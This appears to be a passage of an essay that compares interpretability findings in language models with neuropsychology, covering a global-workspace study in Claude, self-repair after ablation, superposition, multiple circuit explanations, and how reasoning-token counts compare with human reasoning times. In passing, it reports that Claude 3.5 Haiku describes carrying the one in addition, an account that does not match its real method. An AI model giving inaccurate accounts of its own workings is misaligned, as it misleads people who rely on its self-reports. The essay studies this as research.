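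Another experiment comes closer to a crossed pattern. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested adapting a test that pits deliberate control against an automatic response. Persaud and Cowey used a test of this kind in 2008 to argue that blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and a climb up an iron tower, and asked it either to name the country or to name any other country. They then removed the direction for the implied concept, "France" in this example:

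- Removing it from the early workspace layers barely affected naming, but made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often.
- Removing it from the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say the word, whichever instruction it had. This would impair naming and, if anything, help the model avoid the word.

Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the model needs the early representation to suppress the obvious answer, and compare its role to that of the prefrontal cortex. But a stronger tendency to say "France" makes the model better at naming France and worse at avoiding it, so a single process could produce the crossed pattern if the early ablation strengthened that tendency and the late one weakened it. Even without this problem, the result would distinguish between two uses of the J-space, not between the J-space and automatic processing.

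A test based on conditioning, also proposed by Dehaene and Naccache, has given only preliminary results. The test gives the model sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river". Removing the J-space impaired the model's predictions of the last word when many words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. This is another single dissociation that difficulty might explain, since long gaps are presumably harder.

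### How close this comes to a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache consider the study a landmark. They see close parallels with their theory, including the J-space's broad connections and its role in deliberate reasoning. They also think Claude has the same limits on self-knowledge as people, and cite its mistaken account of how it adds numbers. Their reservations mostly concern three features of the human workspace.

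The first is ignition. When a faint stimulus becomes just strong enough for a person to notice, brain activity jumps after about a quarter of a second to a strong, sustained state across much of the brain, rather than rising gradually. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that nobody had shown this in the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues tested for it. They fed the model blends of two country names, in proportions from all one to all the other. In early layers, the model's state changed smoothly with the blend. From about the start of the workspace layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is a real similarity to ignition in the brain, but the same switch also appeared in the model's activity as a whole, though a little less quickly than in the J-space, so it is weak evidence that entry to the J-space in particular is all-or-nothing.

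The second is capacity. People can usually hold three or four items in mind, whereas about 25 word directions are active in the J-space at once, but many of these are variations on one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the list came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared once the model had read the first few, so it was evidently representing the category rather than remembering each word. The true number of concepts could be higher than these counts, because the lens misses any concept that has no single token.

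The third difference, recurrence, is harder to dismiss. Loops between brain areas keep information active in the human workspace. A transformer passes information through its layers once for each token, and later layers can't send it back to earlier ones. Dehaene and Naccache note that successive layers can serve some of the functions of a loop, as they do in mental arithmetic, and that a model can also write a token and then read it. But a person can sustain a thought without putting it into words for much longer than one pass through a model's layers allows.

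In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can conflate. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream works as global workspace theory describes. Butlin and colleagues find the evidence strong for the weakest claim and incomplete for the other two.

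The best evidence for a unified stream comes from attention heads that seem to specialise in carrying J-space information between positions. Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept in the model's activity and asked it what it noticed. It named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they switched off the top 1% of these heads. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower the rate. Butlin and colleagues consider this inconclusive because Gurnee and colleagues chose the heads by their average effect. Each head might carry only some kinds of concept, in which case the J-space would be a collection of separate channels. One could test this by switching off the heads one at a time and checking whether each affects reports about countries, numbers and animals equally.

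Global workspace theory also assumes separate modules for the workspace to connect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of such modules in Claude, and the 46-task study found specialised neurons in other models but no self-contained parts. A model without modules could still make some concepts widely available, but it would have less need for a workspace to pass information between specialised parts.

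## Where the comparison between brain and model breaks down

When part of a language model is damaged, later layers sometimes make up for the loss before the model produces its next token. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, a model can keep an ability even if the ability normally depends on the damaged part. Self-repair violates the assumption of locality that Martha Farah identified, which is that undamaged parts keep working as they did before.

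### Later layers that make up for the damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is removed. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of information they use.

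In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 led those in layer 20 to contribute more than usual. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found that the rest of the model partly compensates when a single attention head is ablated, in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of this self-repair to normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually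 makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in it larger.

Self-repair can hide most of what a set of attention heads does. GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads help to write the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from adding up the heads' individual effects.

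People also recover abilities after a stroke, but recovery usually takes weeks or months, as the surviving tissue changes and the patient practises. The woman who lost her imagined abacus was still calculating in words six months later. A neuropsychologist can therefore test a patient before much recovery has happened. A model compensates for damage within the single pass that computes the next token, which is too soon for anyone to test it first, but an experimenter can prevent the compensation by holding the later parts of the model at their normal activity.

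"Repair" may be the wrong word for some of this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later parts are counterweights, which push against the earlier part even when nothing has been ablated. If one neuron adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first neuron lowers the score by only 0.3, although nothing has taken over its job. The researchers tested 81 parts across four models that judged whether statements were true. In 68 of the parts, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the signal. A part that switched on only when the signal was lost would have contributed the same amount until the signal became weak, and then suddenly more. Of the 68, 52 pushed against the signal and 16 reinforced it.

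That is good evidence for counterweights, but it comes from one task with a one-word answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of compensation in a single model, Pythia-410M, as researchers removed ten heads one at a time. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying suppressed it less.

If a backup explains why an ablation caused only a small loss, the result understates the ablated part's role, because the intact model was relying on that part to produce its answer. The answer really did depend only slightly on the part if the small loss is due to a counterweight instead.

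Gong and colleagues' solution is to ablate again. They measure how much each remaining head matters before and after they remove the known heads, then rank the heads by the increase. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Invented head | Effect before removal | Effect after removal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Important throughout | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

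In GPT-2 Small, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

The same check would strengthen the 46-task study, where ablating one domain's neurons did little harm to performance in the others. Self-repair could explain this only if it protected the other domains much better than the ablated one. That seems unlikely for language and arithmetic, but researchers could test it by removing the language neurons and checking whether other parts of the model then become more important for arithmetic.

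### What goes in place of the missing activity

An experimenter who ablates a neuron has to put some value in its place, and the choice can change the result. Ahmad and colleagues put the choices on one scale:

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

Here *v* is the replacement value. The experimenter records the neuron's activity on a statement and on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The midpoint of the two activities is *m*, and Δ is the second activity minus the first. When *λ* is 1, the neuron carries its normal signal. At 0 it carries no signal about truth, and at −1 it carries the opposite signal.

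Suppose an invented neuron has an activity of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. For the true statement, *m* is 2 and Δ is −2:

| Replacement | Value | *λ* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | Normal signal for "true" |
| Average over many statements | 2.5 | 0.5 | Half the signal remains |
| Midpoint of the pair | 2 | 0 | No signal |
| Activity from the false statement | 1 | −1 | Normal signal for "false" |
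| Zero | 0 | −2 | Twice the normal signal for "false" |

Setting this neuron to zero does much more than remove its signal. On the false statement, the ablation would double the correct signal, so it could impair judgements of true statements and improve judgements of false ones. A researcher might mistake this pattern for a dissociation.

Zero may be an unusual value for a model's neuron, whereas silence is an ordinary state for a brain cell. Hanna and colleagues object to setting units to zero, and Rushing and Nanda extend the objection to any ablation, because it can put a model into a state that no input would produce. The model's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. When Rushing and Nanda set one head's output to zero, the score of the right word rose on tokens where the head had been helping.

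The choice also affects searches for circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey in which Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor decisions about ablation. The paper varies seven analytic choices and finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable.

A pattern that holds under several kinds of replacement is harder to dismiss. In Qwen2.5-32B, the separation between domains remained when Han and colleagues set neurons to zero, although the losses were much smaller. The pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the loss, and comparing that size with a patient's percentage of errors would be a mistake.

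### Neurons that carry several features

A model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the neurons' activity. This arrangement is known as superposition. Here is an invented example with two neurons and three features:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 1 | 0 |
| Carried one | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Mistaken belief | −0.5 | −0.87 |

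These directions are 120° apart. To detect a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activities by that feature's numbers in the table, adds the products, and treats a negative total as zero. If only "carried one" is present, its total is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while the other two features each get −0.5, which counts as zero. This works well if the features seldom occur together, because when two are present, each gets a total of only 0.5.

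Now suppose someone ablates one neuron at a time by setting it to zero. The table shows the total for each feature when it is present:

| Feature present | Intact | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carried one | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mistaken belief | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The plural, carrying and belief features are all equally distant from one another, even though this looks like a double dissociation between grammar on one side and arithmetic and beliefs on the other. A measure of overlap would also give carrying and beliefs a perfect score, because they use exactly the same neurons. They form a pair only because the plural feature happens to line up with neuron 1. If the carrying feature had lined up with it instead, plurals and beliefs would have formed the pair.

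Accidents of this kind should mostly average out over thousands of neurons, and they could hardly explain why Han and colleagues' groups matched four domains the researchers had chosen in advance. They may still explain some of the 3% overlap between tasks from different domains, because a shared neuron could contribute to a different feature in each task.

How often this happens depends on how models store information, which researchers still dispute. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe three views in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). The first is that single neurons have a special role, as the unusually large activity of a few neurons suggests. The second is that information lies along directions that can span several neurons, and the third is that it can take more complicated forms.

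Researchers who hold the second view can ablate directions instead of neurons, as the studies of storytelling and reportable concepts did, but this only partly separates features that share neurons. In the example, removing the "carried one" direction from the activity for a mistaken belief lowers that belief's total from 1 to 0.75.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even if an experimenter could test every part of a network without any of these problems, the results might still fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. The network had to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, was 1. A network could do this by checking for "A or B" and ruling out "A and B", or by checking separately for "A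 without B" and "B without A".

They found 85 circuits that each gave every correct answer alone. On average, they could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in 536 different ways. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. A match had to pass a swap test similar to the one with beer and tea. Changing a step in the algorithm always had to have the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activity in the network. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 different mappings to the network.

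As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, at least up to four. Language models are far larger than these toy networks, but they also have to do far more with the same neurons, so these results do not show how serious the problem of multiple explanations is for language models.

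Evidence is mixed on whether a language model's circuit for a task is unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different parts that did the same job in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is a reason to compare models with people on questions the models answer confidently.

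Different circuits may carry out the same steps, much as the clock and pizza networks share an abstract procedure. This makes it harder to interpret Hanna and colleagues' finding that circuits for different tasks share few connections. A search might find only one of many equivalent circuits for each task, so two searches for the same task could also find circuits with little in common. Researchers could check this by running the search twice on one task with different examples. If those two circuits overlapped no more than circuits for different tasks do, the low overlap between tasks would be little evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms. Testing whether one task's circuit can perform another task largely avoids this problem.

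To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers map the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity, so the activity contains all the information in the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute the steps itself, whatever the network was doing. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm for the task with Mary and John to language models whose weights were still random.

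The problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear maps, which cannot do such calculations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this restriction, noting that nobody has yet found a step in a trained large language model that is stored in a non-linear form. But researchers mostly search with linear maps, so they could easily have missed one. It is also not always clear what counts as non-linear. Sutter and colleagues cite the number helix as evidence of non-linear storage because the numbers lie along a curve, but a linear map can still read off the sines and cosines that define a number's position.

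The longer Sutter and colleagues' models had trained, the simpler the map needed for a perfect match. A map's simplicity is therefore informative, but there is no agreed way to weigh it against accuracy. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether the linear maps they use to match brain recordings with models are too permissive or too restrictive.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. That standard is reasonable for an engineer, but meeting it does not settle whether a model uses a human mechanism. If a human procedure and a non-human one both fit the results, the results are not evidence for the human one over the other. Experiments have to focus on cases where the two procedures give different answers, such as sums where a person would forget to carry.

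### Patterns that may come from human text

When a language model resembles people, it may have picked up the resemblance from the text they wrote.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one when adding 36 and 59 is the clearest example of a model giving a human explanation that doesn't match its own method. It probably learned the explanation, but not the method, from human text. Text records people's answers and explanations, but hardly ever which brain cells they used. Human-like organisation inside a model is therefore stronger evidence than human-like answers that the model reached a solution independently.

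Even the organisation could come partly from differences in how people write about sums and beliefs, and the comparison with GPT-2 could not rule this out. A better experiment would train two models on the same problems, one with the problems as people normally write them and the other with every domain rewritten in the same invented vocabulary and sentence patterns. If the second model still separated arithmetic from beliefs, differences in human writing style could not be the cause.

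There is already some evidence that networks can develop a method for arithmetic without learning it from human prose. The clock and pizza networks learned only from sums, yet both came to place numbers on circles, as GPT-J does. But placing numbers on circles is also one of the ways in which models' arithmetic is least like the arithmetic that schools teach.

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which weakens the suggestion that brains and models separately arrived at a general principle of intelligence. Learning from people does not show that the models' mechanisms differ from ours, since children also learn column addition from other people and then add in columns.

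### Whether equal effort means equal steps

A model that writes out its reasoning gets more steps than a single pass through its layers allows. These extra steps can also mask the effects of damage to the model, as they partly did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on word problems.

Researchers can also compare the length of a model's written reasoning with human thinking time. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) compared how long people took on seven kinds of reasoning task with how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports that the model wrote more on the problems that took people longer, both within and across the kinds of task. Five other models gave similar results.

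Arthur extended the comparison to abductive reasoning, choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something look like part of the act. Participants decide whether the better explanation is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose these problems because their form doesn't show how hard they are, whereas a model might learn which forms of syllogism are hard and write more whenever one appears.

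The study used 160 problems, and 120 people each answered 40 of them. After controlling for problem length, the correlation between people's times and the number of tokens ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in people's times. Models and people also tended to fail on the same problems. People got 82.5% right on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% on those it got wrong, where guessing would give 50%.

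Arthur thinks these shared errors are evidence against the models having memorised the problems, which are public. That is a reasonable point, but the models could have learned the errors themselves from human text. DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, still showed a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step. The difference between this and DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much reasoning training contributes to the match.

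Other studies limit how far the result extends. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that harder content-moderation decisions took both people and models more effort. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words and found a positive correlation for the model o4-mini but no general correspondence across models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing two models' reasoning budgets did not change how well their effort matched people's.

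The number of tokens is also a rough measure of effort. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) discouraged a small model from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm". Its answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter with little loss of accuracy, which means much of the original text was unnecessary. Arthur notes that on some tasks, models can replace written reasoning with meaningless filler tokens and still benefit from the extra computation.

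Several critics, including Marin Dujmović, have questioned whether these correlations reveal anything about shared algorithms. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. They are right, but the explanation could simply be that hard problems require more work from almost any system. Someone adding in columns on paper and someone using an abacus both take longer to add ten-digit numbers than two-digit ones, so their times would correlate strongly even though they use different procedures.

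Timing is more useful when only some procedures predict the difference being measured. People are slower to compare two numbers that are close together, even when the first digits settle the answer. Researchers could give a reasoning model many pairs of numbers, some close and some far apart, and measure how much it writes before answering. If it wrote more for the close pairs, that would be better evidence of a shared procedure than a correlation between human response times and the length of the model's reasoning across all kinds of problems.
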